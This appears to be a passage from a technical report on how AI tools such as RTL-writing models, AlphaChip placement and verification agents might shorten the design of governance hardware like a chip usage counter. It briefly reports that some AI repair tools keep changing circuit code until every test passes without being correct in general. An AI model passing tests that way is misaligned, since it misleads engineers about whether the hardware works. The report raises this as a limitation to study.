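OpenAI's work with AMD is more informative because it involves a commercial accelerator. AMD's engineers had spent years refining the circuits of its flagship GPU. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of the RTL and improved PPA by up to 14% (see also Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*). AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to manufacture and saved others for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

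Changes of this kind go beyond what ordinary synthesis software usually does. If a circuit adds 16 numbers one after another, the signal has to pass through 15 adders in a row. If it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it still needs 15 adders, but the signal passes through only four. A model that edits the RTL can also move work between clock cycles or let two operations share a circuit. On OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, for example, a redesigned multiplier finishes in one cycle instead of two and uses about 15% less area. But the surrounding circuits may be designed to receive the result after two cycles, so engineers have to check the timing of the results as well as their values.

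The 14% figure is the best improvement in certain blocks, so the finished GPU will not be 14% better overall. 雷峰网 notes that the companies have not said how much of the gain is in power, speed or area. They also have not published measurements from finished AMD chips. Still, AMD's decision to send some of the changes to manufacturing is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, since a mistake would be expensive.

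OpenAI says the work achieved about a year's worth of progress in under five months. This is the closest result to a measurement of time saved on a commercial accelerator, but no second team did the same work without AI, so the year is an estimate of how long such progress normally takes. The progress was in power, performance and area (PPA), which does not necessarily lead to an earlier tape-out.

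### A guarantee processor as a design task

The guarantee processor of a flexHEG is a useful test of how far these results apply. A simple version might have a small RISC-V core to run the rule-checking code, circuits for encryption and signatures, and counters for the accelerator's operations. It also needs a connection to the accelerator's data path, the route data takes through the chip. Agents have already built circuits similar to some of these parts.

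| Part | Closest result so far | Main work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V core | VerCore and OpenAI's versions of Ibex and PicoRV32 | Choosing and adapting an open core |
| Encryption | Verkor's circuit for the AES standard | Detecting altered data and protecting the keys |
| Signatures and random numbers | None of these projects built them | A circuit for signatures and a physical source of randomness |
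| Usage counters | Much simpler than circuits that agents have built | Deciding what to count and getting reliable signals |
| Connection to the accelerator | Verkor's addition to an open network switch | Access to a private design, much higher speeds and new tests |

The core is the closest match, but AI saves little time there because engineers can already download a suitable one. Ibex, for instance, is the main processor in OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. An agent might make Ibex faster or smaller, but engineers would then have to repeat tests that the existing version has already passed. It would probably be better to use an existing core unchanged in a first guarantee processor.

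Encryption offers more to gain. Judging by the relative run times Verkor gives, its agent designed an AES circuit in about 48 hours. The circuit handles more than 100 gigabits per second on an FPGA and more than 400 in the research model of a 7-nanometre process. At the higher speed, two copies could in principle encrypt an 800-gigabit network link, and four could encrypt a 1,600-gigabit one. The agent tested the circuit with official examples and about 100,000 random inputs.

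This circuit would need more work before it could go into a guarantee processor. It hides the contents of a message but does not detect whether someone has altered the message in transit. Verkor's instructions also said that power and area did not matter, but they do matter for a governance feature. For the larger accelerator, Verkor told the agent not to handle any errors. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but an attacker may cause errors on purpose to get past a security check.

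An agent could probably write a counter in minutes, but the specification has to get the details right. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. On an H100 doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it would reset to zero after about five hours, so it needs more bits or has to count in larger units. The specification also has to define whether an 8-bit multiplication counts the same as a 16-bit one, and what happens to the total when the power goes off. Most importantly, the counter needs a signal from the accelerator that reliably shows when an operation takes place.

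Existing results cover that signal and the rest of the connection to the accelerator least. In the nearest example, Verkor's agent added circuits to an open-source network switch to sum numbers from several incoming packets, a common operation in AI training. Verkor reports that the run took less than four hours and that the agent tested the result with about 23,000 simulated packets. This shows that an agent can fit a new function into someone else's design.

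However, the agent had the switch's complete code and a set of working tests, and Verkor's engineers had specified in detail where the new circuits should go. The switch was also small, with four ports and a 64-bit bus. Even at 1 GHz, that bus carries only 64 gigabits per second, less than a tenth of what an 800-gigabit link needs. The code for an Nvidia or Google accelerator is private, so an outside team could not give it to even a very capable agent.

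The AMD project suggests that a willing manufacturer can solve the access problem. OpenAI's models worked on AMD's RTL, including the kinds of control and data-movement circuits that a guarantee processor would have to connect to. But the models' changes were meant to preserve what the GPU did, so engineers could check the new version against the old one. A governance feature changes what the chip does. If it has to stop a training run at a limit, engineers can use the old GPU to check that ordinary work still runs correctly, but not that the limit works.

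Most of the other agents had a similar advantage. VerCore had Spike, the AES circuit had a trusted software library, and the 80-hour accelerator had an existing program to compare with. For a guarantee processor, people would first have to write a precise model of the rules, including what should happen when a developer tries to evade them. Petrie and Aarne's allowance of about 24 person-years for describing workloads and verifying the descriptions gives some idea of how much work this would take. An agent could help write the model, but if it misunderstood a rule in the same way in both the model and the RTL, the two would agree and the test would pass.

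A retrofit on a network card avoids part of the problem, because the guarantee processor can use published standards for network traffic and for connections within the server. An agent could design much more of that version without the accelerator's private code. If the network card's manufacturer cooperated, the team could also use an FPGA to test the design on real traffic within weeks of having a good specification.

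For a block inside the accelerator, the planner should ask the manufacturer for a description of the connection and a model to test against before considering who will write the RTL. The team can develop the encryption, counters and rule-checking code while it waits, but finishing those parts sooner hardly helps if the manufacturer is slow to respond.

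## Laying out the chip: AlphaChip and commercial tools

Once the RTL works, engineers turn it into a layout that a factory can print, a stage called physical design. Google has used AI for part of this stage on its own accelerators since 2020, well before agents could write useful RTL. The tools can cut some tasks from weeks to hours. However, engineers repeatedly change and check the layout, so the effect on the schedule depends largely on how many rounds a tool can avoid.

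### From netlist to finished layout

Synthesis software first converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and their connections. Most components are tiny logic gates called standard cells, and a large block contains millions of them. A block may also have a few hundred macros, which are much larger ready-made components such as memories.

Physical design starts with floorplanning. Engineers divide the chip among its blocks, then choose positions for the macros inside each block. They try to keep connected parts close together, because long wires slow down signals and use more power. A quick estimate of the wire a connection needs is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its end points:

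(max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*).

For end points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), this gives an estimate of 3 + 4 = 7 units. Adding up the estimates for all connections gives a rough score for a floorplan before anyone routes the wires.

Engineers then lay out the power grid, a mesh of wires that supplies the whole block, and software places the standard cells between the macros. Next, the software builds the clock tree, a branching network that carries the clock signal to the circuit's storage elements. The signal has to reach them at nearly the same moment, or some will store a value too early or too late. Routing software then draws the remaining wires on several layers of metal. Where there isn't enough room for all the wires, some take a detour.

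Once the wires are in place, engineers can calculate delays accurately. A path's slack is the time available minus the time the signal takes, so a late signal has negative slack. Timing closure means removing all negative slack, for example by using stronger gates or moving cells closer together. A change that fixes one path can make another late.

Finally, software checks the layout against the factory's rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires, and confirms that the drawn circuit still matches the netlist. Chen and colleagues say there are thousands of these rules, many of them negotiable.

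A failure at any step can send engineers back to the floorplan. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that EDA tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a single placement. If the result is bad, engineers revise the floorplan or ask the RTL designers to change the code. Google's engineers repeated this cycle for several months on an earlier TPU.

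### How AlphaChip places macros

The method in that paper, which Google later named AlphaChip, automates macro placement. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error based on a score. A neural network places the macros one at a time, from largest to smallest, and receives a score once the layout is complete.

The software first turns the netlist into a graph. It groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, so that each node is either a macro or a cluster. An edge between two nodes has a weight of 1 if they connect without passing through a storage element. The weight halves with each storage element in between, and nodes separated by more than four have no edge.

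A graph neural network then describes each node as a list of numbers, starting with simple facts such as the node's type, width and height. The network computes a new description of each edge from the two nodes it joins, then of each node from the average of its edges. After several repetitions, the numbers for a memory also reflect the circuits around it. This lets the network apply what it has learned to netlists outside its training data.

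The block's area becomes a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. For each macro, the network gives every grid cell a probability, and the software rules out cells where the macro would not fit or would make the area too dense. It picks one of the remaining cells and moves on to the next macro. When all the macros are in place, a simpler method positions the clusters by treating their connections as springs. The reward for the finished layout is

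*R* = −*W* − λ*C* − γ*D*,

where *W* is the estimated wire length, *C* is congestion and *D* is density. The weights λ and γ determine how much congestion and density count, and the paper sets both to 0.01. Congestion is the average over the most crowded 10% of grid cells. All three terms are bad, so a better layout has a reward closer to zero. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that choices which led to high rewards become more likely.

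The reward is an approximation because the real evaluation is too slow. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of examples, and 10,000 evaluations of 72 hours each would take 82 years if run one after another.

AlphaChip can also train on earlier blocks first, which is called pre-training. For the paper's main results, the network pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks. It then took up to six hours to adapt to each of five new blocks, using 16 GPUs and 160 ordinary processors. The well-known claim that AlphaChip produces a floorplan in "under six hours" comes from that second step.

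Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the five layouts with those of Google's engineers. In all five, AlphaChip's slowest path was less late than the engineers'. But its total lateness over all paths was worse in three, and its wires were slightly longer in two. The layouts were therefore comparable overall and in some respects better. The difference in design time is harder to judge, because the comparison is between one run of a program and months of human work that included many revisions and a lot of waiting for EDA tools.

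Google later used AlphaChip in its products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* also credits AlphaChip with layouts for recent TPU generations. Each layout covers one block, and a chip has dozens. In a 2022 presentation, Mirhoseini and Goldie listed floorplanning the whole chip as a next step.

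### The dispute over AlphaChip

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results. Google had released much of its code but not its TPU blocks, so they rebuilt missing parts and used public designs. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, presented at the chip-layout conference ISPD in 2023, reported that commercial software and simulated annealing both did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes many small random changes to a layout, keeping the improvements and occasionally accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

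Igor Markov makes a broader case against the AlphaChip paper in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argues that the paper used a weak version of simulated annealing as a baseline, gave results for only five private blocks, and did not disclose that AlphaChip used initial positions from a commercial tool. He also objects that the six hours exclude pre-training and cover only the macros, while other software places every component. He adds that the paper reports design time falling from "days or weeks to hours" without breaking that time down, so readers cannot tell how much of it was idle or spent changing the design's function.

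Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not tested their method properly. The team had skipped pre-training, which they compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. It had also used half as many GPUs and about a twentieth as many processes to collect training data, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies. They say the initial positions were unnecessary, and report a test in which leaving them out made no difference. They also describe a blind study at Google on 20 TPU blocks, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, and tied on the remaining blocks. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the full comparison.

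Several participants have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-written one of the two critical studies he reviewed. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip claimed to beat. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which promises to cut chip design from years to weeks. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that the company had raised $335 million by January 2026. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper in 2023, investigated, and removed the warning a year later when it published an addendum by the authors.

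The San Diego team then repeated its tests with most of the missing pieces and reported the results in the 2026 revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which has now passed peer review. The team started from Google's own pre-trained model, used 256 data-collecting processes instead of 26, doubled the recommended amount of training and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. The table shows the results for two of the larger 7-nanometre designs, BlackParrot (a four-core processor with 220 macros) and MemPool (part of a many-core processor, with 324 macros).

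| Method | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: hours | MemPool: wire (m) | MemPool: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 | 58 | 27.2 | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 10 | 26.9 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 0.2 | 26.2 | 0.6 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 1.1 |
| Human expert | 6.5 | under 12 | 24.6 | under 12 |

The team estimates that its computers trained AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's recommended setup would have. Adjusting for that and for the doubled training would reduce AlphaChip's time from 58 hours to about 11, which is still much longer than the 39 minutes Cadence's placer took.

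The results were less one-sided on other measures. Across nine combinations of design and process, AlphaChip had less total lateness than simulated annealing in six. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires in seven and scored better on AlphaChip's own reward in six. Pre-training made little difference to AlphaChip's training time when the design was a small processor. But on a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip found a usable layout only with pre-training.

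The reward may be part of the problem. On Google's public test design, with both weights at 0.5, AlphaChip's layout gets a higher reward (−0.76) than a human expert's (−1.13), yet the human layout has slightly shorter wires after detailed placement. In a sample of 30 AlphaChip layouts of another version of this processor, the rank correlation between the reward and the final result was 0.40 for wire length but below 0.1 for both measures of lateness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward always ranks layouts correctly, and 0 that it doesn't help rank them. Goldie and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism by noting that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated targets.

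As of late 2026, the public evidence favours the critics on whether AlphaChip is better than other placement tools. Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the 2021 claims as of November 2025. Google did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them. Research on the method continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many examples, and favours learning the reward from layouts by human experts.

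AlphaChip is probably still of some use to Google, since a company is unlikely to put bad layouts in its most important chips for several generations. Markov suggests that Google may use bad layouts in blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, but Goldie and colleagues reject this. Another of his suggestions is more plausible. He cites follow-up work by Google's team in which pre-training improved quality mainly when the training designs were earlier versions of the same block. AlphaChip may therefore suit a firm that keeps revising its own chips. There would be no earlier versions to train it on for a first guarantee processor, but there would be for later ones.

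### What AlphaChip means for the schedule

The dispute matters less for lead time than for the choice of tool. Software can place a block's macros in hours whether Google or its critics are right, and Cadence's placer has been available since 2019. A planner should therefore assume that macro placement takes hours, and should not count on AlphaChip to save more time than existing tools do.

Google's dates show no obvious acceleration. The TPU v5e taped out in August 2020, the v5p in September 2021 and Trillium in October 2022. The number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25, but each gap between tape-outs was 13 months. Three dates are weak evidence, since the chips differ and Google may time tape-outs to suit its data centres. Still, they don't support a forecast that better floorplanning will take months off a schedule.

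Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip has sped up the TPU design cycle, but not by how many weeks. It also says that the chip company MediaTek has extended the tool to speed up development of its most advanced chips. The original paper predicts a saving of thousands of hours of human effort per TPU generation. For a team of 50 people working 40 hours a week, saving 4,000 hours would shorten the schedule by at most two weeks.

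Chip teams also need time to trust a new layout tool. Goldie and colleagues recall that they "had to work for a long time" before the TPU team would use their layouts, even after AlphaChip did better on the usual measures. A governance programme that adopts an unfamiliar layout tool should expect a similar delay, or use the tool on a less urgent chip first.

### Commercial tools that search for settings

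Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus instead automate the choice of settings for ordinary layout software, such as how tightly to pack the cells, how much effort to spend on timing, and how much delay to allow between branches of the clock tree. Engineers traditionally choose these from experience, wait for a run to finish and try again. The optimisers launch many runs with different settings, compare the resulting power, speed and area, and use the results to choose the next settings. This is much like the search for an architecture, except that the circuit's function stays the same.

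Suppose a run takes two days and a good result requires 60 runs. Done one at a time, they would take 120 days. Done 20 at a time, they would take three rounds, or six days. If the optimiser learns which settings to avoid and needs only 40 runs, the search takes four days. Most of the saving comes from extra computers and software licences, which an engineer could also use without AI. The search can't finish faster than a single run, however many computers there are.

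Some of the improvement may also be luck. Cheng and colleagues ran simulated annealing ten times on the same processor, changing only the random starting point. The total lateness averaged 94 nanoseconds but was only 37 in the best run. They also note that changing the clock period by a trillionth of a second is enough to alter the output of Cadence's placer. Picking the best of many runs is a good way to design a chip, but comparing that result with an engineer's single attempt exaggerates the AI's contribution.

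In August 2026 a Siemens executive told journalists in Seoul that AI could cut chip design time by up to ten times, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time by Up to 10x*. This is the vendor's own best-case figure, and the article does not link it to any finished chip. A tenfold gain on a single task would also shorten the whole schedule by far less. As with Cognichip, a planner needs a comparison of finished projects before relying on the number.

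Chen and colleagues report that AI models for physical design often fail to adapt to new designs or manufacturing processes, and that current methods do not scale well to detailed routing. These weaknesses could be a problem for a guarantee processor, which is a new kind of circuit and may have to fit into a crowded chip.

### Adding a governance block to a nearly finished chip

Suppose an accelerator is close to tape-out when a regulator asks for a guarantee processor. The RTL for the new block is ready, and the block would take up 0.5% of the chip, which on a chip of 800 square millimetres is a square 2 mm on each side. Even at that size, adding it affects every later step of the layout.

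The first problem is space. In the designs Cheng and colleagues tested, components filled 68% of the area. The remaining 32% was spread between the components, and the software needs room there for wires and late repairs. To clear a 2 mm square, engineers would probably have to move macros and the cells around them.

Engineers next have to extend the power grid to the new block and check that its neighbours still get enough voltage when everything runs at once. Google assumes in its code that the grid takes up 18% of the space for wires, so the new block's wires have to share the rest with other signal wires. Engineers also have to extend the clock tree and rebalance it so that the clock signal still reaches all parts on time.

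Routing and timing are likely to cause the most trouble. A block that inspects the accelerator's data needs wires to the data path, which may be on the other side of the chip. Other signals may have to go around the new block. If a signal had 20 picoseconds of slack and the detour adds 35, it arrives 15 picoseconds late. A stronger gate may fix this. Otherwise, engineers might split the path with an extra storage element. The signal then arrives one clock cycle later, so they have to change the RTL and test the function again.

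Finally, the whole layout has to pass the factory's rule checks again. Engineers would try to keep the changes within one region to leave the other blocks unchanged. But they can't sign off the new region alone, because its power, clock and wires connect to the rest of the chip.

Suppose that revising the floorplan by hand takes two days and evaluating it takes three, in line with Google's upper figure of 72 hours. Five rounds then take 25 days. A tool that revises the floorplan in six hours reduces each round to 3.25 days and the total to about 16. Floorplanning is eight times faster, but the layout is finished only 35% sooner because evaluation still takes three days per round.

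Even saving those nine days may not bring tape-out forward by nine days. If another team needs 21 days to test the changed RTL, tape-out moves only four days earlier, from day 25 to day 21. If that team needs 30 days, the project saves no time.

The quality of the floorplan can matter more than the speed of the tool. If better floorplans cut the rounds from five to three, the layout takes about 10 days. If worse ones require eight rounds, it takes 26 days, which is longer than doing it by hand. The AlphaChip dispute could therefore affect a real schedule. A planner should test competing tools on a similar block and count the rounds until the layout passes all checks.

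Faster floorplanning therefore brings tape-out forward when the layout is the last unfinished task and each round of layout work requires a new floorplan. This situation is most likely when a late requirement forces engineers to move large blocks. Faster floorplanning also helps early in a project, when architects can compare several positions for the guarantee processor before they settle the rest of the chip's design.

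A governance programme can avoid much of this work by asking the chip designer to reserve space from the start. The designer would leave an empty area near the data path and plan its power, clock and signal connections before the regulator settles the details. If the block arrives late, engineers can fit it in without moving its neighbours, although they still have to close timing and repeat the final checks. The reserved area costs money on every chip, even if no government ever requires the feature. But if the designer leaves no room and the requirement arrives after tape-out, the block has to wait for a respin.

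## Checking that the design works

A layout can pass all the factory's checks even if the circuit does not behave as specified. Engineers look for such errors through functional verification, which they begin while still writing the RTL, continue during layout, and normally finish before tape-out. Verification is often on the critical path, so a tool that shortened it could bring tape-out forward.

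### Simulation, emulation and proof

Most verification uses simulation. Engineers write a test bench, software that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. To test a usage counter, a test bench might run 1,000 multiplications and check that the total rises by 1,000. The expected outputs usually come from a reference model, a simpler program that does the same job as the circuit. Engineers write some tests by hand and use software to generate many more at random. They rerun the whole collection, called a regression, whenever the design changes.

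Coverage measures how much of the design's behaviour the tests have reached. Engineers list the situations that matter, such as a reset during a multiplication. If the tests have reached 45 of 50 situations, coverage is 90%, and the engineers write more tests to reach the last five, a process called coverage closure. But a circuit can reach a situation and handle it wrongly, and the percentage excludes any situation that nobody listed.

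Simulation is too slow for long programs, so engineers also use emulators, large machines whose chips they configure to behave like the design. An emulator running at a million ticks per second would take about 17 minutes to reproduce one second of a 1 GHz chip's work, compared with 28 hours for the simulator in the earlier example. This speed lets engineers try real firmware before tape-out, though an emulator still tests only the programs run on it.

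Formal verification can cover every possible input. Engineers write a property, for instance that the chip never starts work before its licence check has finished. A formal tool then proves that no sequence of inputs can break the property, finds a sequence that does, or runs out of time. The main obstacle, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026), is that the number of possible states grows too quickly in large designs. Formal verification therefore suits small, critical blocks, such as many parts of a guarantee processor.

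### Late projects and faulty first chips

Siemens and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey the industry about verification. According to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, the latest survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. The summary gives no percentage for late projects, but Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75% were late in the 2024 survey, up from about two-thirds historically.

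Few first chips are good enough for production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of custom-chip respondents reported getting a working chip without a respin, down from 14.4% in 2024 and around 30% historically. If all 320 participants answered the question, 5% is only 16 people. The longer trend is also less certain because the organisers changed how they recruit participants in 2024. However, many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, so the survey is fairly relevant to governance hardware.

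Siemens warns against blaming respins on any single cause. Logic errors still lead to many of them, but so do problems with firmware, security, power and timing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that every block can pass its checks and the product can still fail when the blocks interact under real conditions. A guarantee processor has to interact with the accelerator, its firmware and the network, so it is exposed to this kind of failure.

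A planner should therefore expect at least one respin, which usually adds months. The one-in-four chance in the earlier example would be optimistic for a new accelerator.

Verification also needs more people than design. Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 survey, in which the average project had over 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers at its peak. The design engineers also spent about half their time on verification. On these figures, verification takes about three-quarters of the two groups' combined time, so an AI tool that wrote all the RTL would leave most of their work still to be done.

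### What AI can do

Most teams already use some AI for verification. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using it beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as well as LLMs. First-chip success has fallen despite this widespread use, though it might have fallen further without AI.

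One common use is writing tests for situations that the existing tests miss. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, built an agent that gives an LLM the RTL and the name of one missed situation, runs the test that the LLM writes, and repeats. Vedantam tried it on three small designs:

| Design | Coverage before | Coverage after |
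|---|---|---|
| Buffer between two clocks | 91.7% | 100% |
| Serial transmitter | 88.9% | 100% |
| Bridge between two on-chip buses | 67.4% | 100% |

All 12 logged runs reached 100% within eight rounds, and one of the slower runs cost about $0.50. But Vedantam did not compare the agent with ordinary random tests, which might also have reached some of the 20 missed situations. Runs that started with notes from an earlier session made no progress, and the table leaves them out. The agent also doesn't check whether the circuit handles data correctly during the new tests. A separate monitor that did check the data found a bug in Vedantam's test bench, which had been in use for more than 50 days.

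LLMs can also write formal properties. *AssertLLM2* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks could overstate how useful these are, because they checked whether a tool could read and prove a property, but not whether it would catch a bug. For example, a tool can easily prove that a counter is never negative if the counter cannot represent negative numbers.

In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written properties catch bugs that ordinary tests miss. They used an LLM to insert 564 bugs into four blocks of OpenTitan, the open security chip design. The functional regression tests missed 241 of these. After removing duplicates, harmless changes, bugs that the tests never triggered and some cases that their tools couldn't handle, they had 68 left.

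Claude Opus 5.5 then received the specification and a record of the circuit's signals during the tests, but not the RTL. It detected the effects of 55 of the 68 bugs. In a separate step, it wrote properties to capture what it had found, and a formal tool checked them. A property counted only if it failed on the faulty circuit and held on the original. This confirmed 41 bugs, compared with 11 when the model had no record of the signals. The median run took 9.6 minutes.

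This is good evidence that AI can find bugs that a mature test bench misses. The properties themselves were less impressive. Only 71 of 167 met the standard, and 86 failed on the original circuit too. Many of those 86 correctly expressed a documented requirement that OpenTitan's own RTL does not follow. The formal tool could reject them automatically because the researchers had the original circuit. On a real project, an engineer would have to decide for each failure whether the circuit, the property or the documentation was wrong.

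AI might also make formal tools faster. These tools turn the question of whether a property can fail into a long logical formula, and a program called a solver searches for values of the variables that make the formula true. An AI model could suggest which variable to try first. This is fairly safe because a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof if the solver still checks every step. Chen and colleagues mention AI-based strategies for solving such problems but do not report a speed-up.

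Sorting test failures is among the most common uses in the survey. A single bug can make hundreds of tests fail, so AI tools group similar failures, trace them to a likely cause and propose a repair. Some tools keep changing the RTL until every test passes. The developers of one such tool, UVLLM, found that a repair can pass the available tests without being correct in general, according to Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues.

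### Synopsys' Autopilot agents

Synopsys announced its Autopilot platform on 28 September 2026 in a press release, reproduced by Design & Reuse as *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. The platform's "long-horizon" agents plan and carry out whole workflows, including verification, and use narrower agents for tasks such as coverage closure. They run Synopsys' existing simulators and formal tools, and the platform stores information about the design between tasks. Customers can also connect their own AI models. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, counts seven specialised agents and reports that Synopsys expected to make the platform generally available by the end of the year.

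In July, Synopsys (2026) announced a related system, developed with Microsoft, that finds the causes of failures without human help. Customers could already evaluate it.

Synopsys reports "up to 50x faster verification closure", 20% higher coverage and a 30% gain in productivity. Its press release does not give the size of the designs or explain how customers measured these figures. The much smaller productivity gain suggests that the fiftyfold speed-up applies to a narrow task.

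If all verification became 50 times faster, the project would speed up by much less. Suppose verification took half of the project's calendar time and nothing else ran alongside it. By Amdahl's law, the project would be 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/50), or about 1.96, times as fast. If only coverage closure became 50 times faster, and it took a tenth of the project's time, the project would be about 1.11 times as fast.

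### When the test repeats the mistake

A more basic problem with AI-written tests is that a model that writes both the RTL and the tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a regulator's rules count a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, as two operations, but the model misreads them and counts it as one. The RTL and the tests will probably agree, and every test will pass. Coverage can reach 100%, and a formal tool can prove that the counter correctly implements the wrong rule. For a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> multiply-accumulates, the counter would show 10<sup>26</sup> operations instead of the correct 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

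Such misreadings are a known source of errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) attributes most errors to causes such as ambiguous specifications, misread diagrams and gaps in hardware knowledge, rather than to weak reasoning. Models have improved since then, but a better model still cannot determine which of two reasonable readings a regulator intended. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) adds that rewriting the RTL does not help if the model has misinterpreted the specification.

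The test can also be wrong when the circuit is right. In a case from *VHDLSuite* (2026), an LLM wrote a correct circuit but miscalculated one of the expected values in the test. After it corrected that value, the unchanged circuit passed all 132 samples. If the researchers' system had allowed fewer attempts, it would have discarded the correct design.

If the model that writes the tests doesn't see the RTL, it can't copy mistakes from the code. *Spec2Cov* (2026) recommends showing a model the code only once it is trying to close the remaining gaps in coverage. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes another approach, which is to generate several imperfect circuits from the same specification and use them to look for mistakes in the test bench. Neither method reliably catches a misreading of the specification that the circuits and the tests share. Using models from different companies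 might help, but an ambiguous sentence in the specification can mislead them all.

It would be safer for the people who wrote the rule to work out some examples by hand before anyone writes the RTL. One example might be that 100 multiply-accumulates must add 200 to the total. An engineer who did not design the circuit could then turn these examples into tests. This would probably take days, much less time than a respin.

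### Rewritten circuits and new functions

When AI rewrites an existing circuit, engineers can use the old version as the reference. An equivalence checker gives both versions the same inputs and tries to prove that their outputs always match. Engineers routinely use such tools to confirm that synthesis has not changed what the RTL does. The method suits AI-written improvements because a model can propose many versions and the checker can reject the faulty ones. If a new version finishes a cycle earlier, engineers also have to specify which outputs to compare.

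This check compares the new design with the original, so it won't catch a flaw they share. If the old counter fails to count an operation during a reset, an equivalent new counter will miss it too.

A new governance feature has no original to compare with, but engineers can switch it off in the RTL and use equivalence checking to try to prove that the modified accelerator then behaves exactly like the old one. A proof would reassure customers that the disabled feature won't disrupt their work. The feature itself still needs its own tests and properties, so fast results on rewritten circuits are a poor guide to how long the feature will take to verify.

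### A counter that must never undercount

Suppose a regulator requires that the usage counter never show fewer operations than the accelerator has performed. Let *e*(*t*) be the number of operations that the accelerator reports finishing in clock cycle *t*, and let *C*(*t*) be the counter's value after that cycle. The requirement is that, for every *t*,

*C*(*t*) ≥ *e*(1) + *e*(2) + … + *e*(*t*).

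The sum on the right grows without limit, which makes it awkward for a formal tool. Engineers can instead prove a rule about a single cycle:

*C*(*t* + 1) ≥ *C*(*t*) + *e*(*t* + 1).

If the counter starts at zero and always rises by at least the number of new operations, it can never fall behind.

The 64-bit counter from the earlier example breaks this rule when it passes its maximum and returns to zero. At about 1 GHz, the H100 in that example completes roughly a million operations per tick, so a simulator running at 10,000 ticks per second would take about 58 years to reach that point. A formal tool that checks the rule from every possible starting value can find the failure almost immediately. An engineer could also find it by starting a simulation near the maximum, but would have to think to try that.

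A 96-bit counter would last over two million years at the same speed. It would still break the rule when it reached its maximum, so the engineers would have to either assume that it never gets there or make the accelerator stop before it does. If they make that assumption, they should write it down, because the proof depends on it.

The exact wording of the property also matters. If the circuit takes three cycles to add new operations to the total, the property fails even though the counter misses none of them. The engineers would have to allow for the delay by requiring *C*(*t* + 3) to be at least the sum up to cycle *t*. In Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues' study, most of the wrong properties for one block failed because their time limits were tighter than the circuit's. The property also permits overcounting, so a counter stuck at an enormous number would pass. A second property has to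 limit how far the counter can exceed the sum.

A successful proof covers every sequence of inputs to the RTL that the assumptions allow, including sequences that nobody would think to test. An equivalence check can then confirm that the logic gates do the same thing. Several questions remain open:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the accelerator report every operation? | Check the signal from each unit that does arithmetic, then run known workloads on an emulator |
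| Does the circuit's definition of an operation match the rule? | Test it on examples that the regulator has worked out by hand |
| Does the total survive a reset or power cut? | Test the memory and firmware that save it |
| Does the firmware report the right total? | Test the firmware and the circuit together |
| Does the manufactured chip match the design? | Test the first samples, then every unit |
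| Can someone tamper with the counter? | Test it against deliberate attacks |

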